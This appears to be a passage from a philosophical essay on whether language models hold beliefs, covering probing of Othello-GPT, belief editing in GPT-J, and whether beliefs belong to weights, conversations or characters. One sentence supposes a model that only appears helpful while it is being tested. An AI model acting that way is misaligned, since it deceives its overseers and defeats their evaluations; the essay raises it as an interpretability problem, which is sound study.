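Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models satisfy key conditions from several leading theories of representation. Chalmers reduces many of these theories to two tests. A state represents something if it carries information about that thing and the system uses the state accordingly. Researchers used probes to show that Othello-GPT's representation of the board passes the first test, and altered the representation to show that it passes the second.

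Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods which match features or circuits to beliefs are too fragile to settle such questions, and they want to ground interpretation in behaviour. Attempts to edit a model's beliefs give this view some support. After researchers changed the model GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it advised people wanting to see the tower to go to Rome, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome would normally do both, so the change had only some of the effects of a belief.

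Requiring one stored state per belief would be too strict even for people. Futrell and Mahowald repeat Dennett's example that we all believe the moon is not made of cheese, even those of us who had never thought about it. Nothing in a person's head has to correspond to that belief until someone asks about it.

How closely a model's internals must match a belief ascribed to it depends on what the belief is supposed to explain. "The model thinks the doctor's name is Orvendahl" can be a good summary of what the model will say, whatever is inside. "It answered Austin *because* it took Dallas to be in Texas" is a causal claim, which would be false if the model had used only a direct association between Dallas and Austin. Internal evidence matters most when two ascriptions fit everything a model has done so far. For example, a model that wants to help may behave the same in tests as one that wants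 to appear helpful for as long as people are testing it. To tell them apart, researchers have to look inside or find a situation in which the two would act differently.

#### Who or what has the beliefs?

If we say the model remembers that the doctor's name is "Orvendahl", "the model" can't easily mean the network. The same weights may be processing another user's text at that moment, and in that text the doctor's name is Ormsby. A belief that belonged to the weights would have to include both names.

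Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. He calls it a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs, which leaves open whether they are beliefs in the full sense. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, summarises Chalmers's reasons for rejecting other candidates. We can't be talking to the weights, because they are only numbers and compute nothing by themselves. We can't be talking to a particular machine, because one machine handles many conversations and a conversation can move between machines. We also can't be talking to one model running across several machines, because a program can switch models partway through a conversation without seeming to end it.

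*Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares such an entity to an online shopping cart, which many computers around the world may store and update. People still consider the cart real, and shoppers can rely on its contents.

The surname fits this account well because it moves with the text. If the program sends the story to a different model after "Dr Or", the second model computes its own keys and values from the text and can still continue with "vend". General knowledge doesn't transfer this way. A model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France can use that fact in every conversation, but a replacement model may not have learned the same facts.

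The character is a third candidate. Jonathan Birch argues that characters have no minds and exist only as the user's projections, partly because a single character's replies may come from several models on different machines. Keeling and Street (2026) disagree, treating a character's mind as a real pattern in the conversation that can persist even though the processing behind it is scattered.

A character may not know something that the conversation contains. Suppose a user asks for a scene in which the doctor meets her new landlord, who has never heard of her. The landlord asks for her name, and the doctor replies "Orvendahl". The name was already in the conversation, but the model would be wrong to let the landlord use it before she told him. We have to treat the landlord as not knowing the name to predict his question, but we also have to know that the name is in the text to predict the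 doctor's answer.
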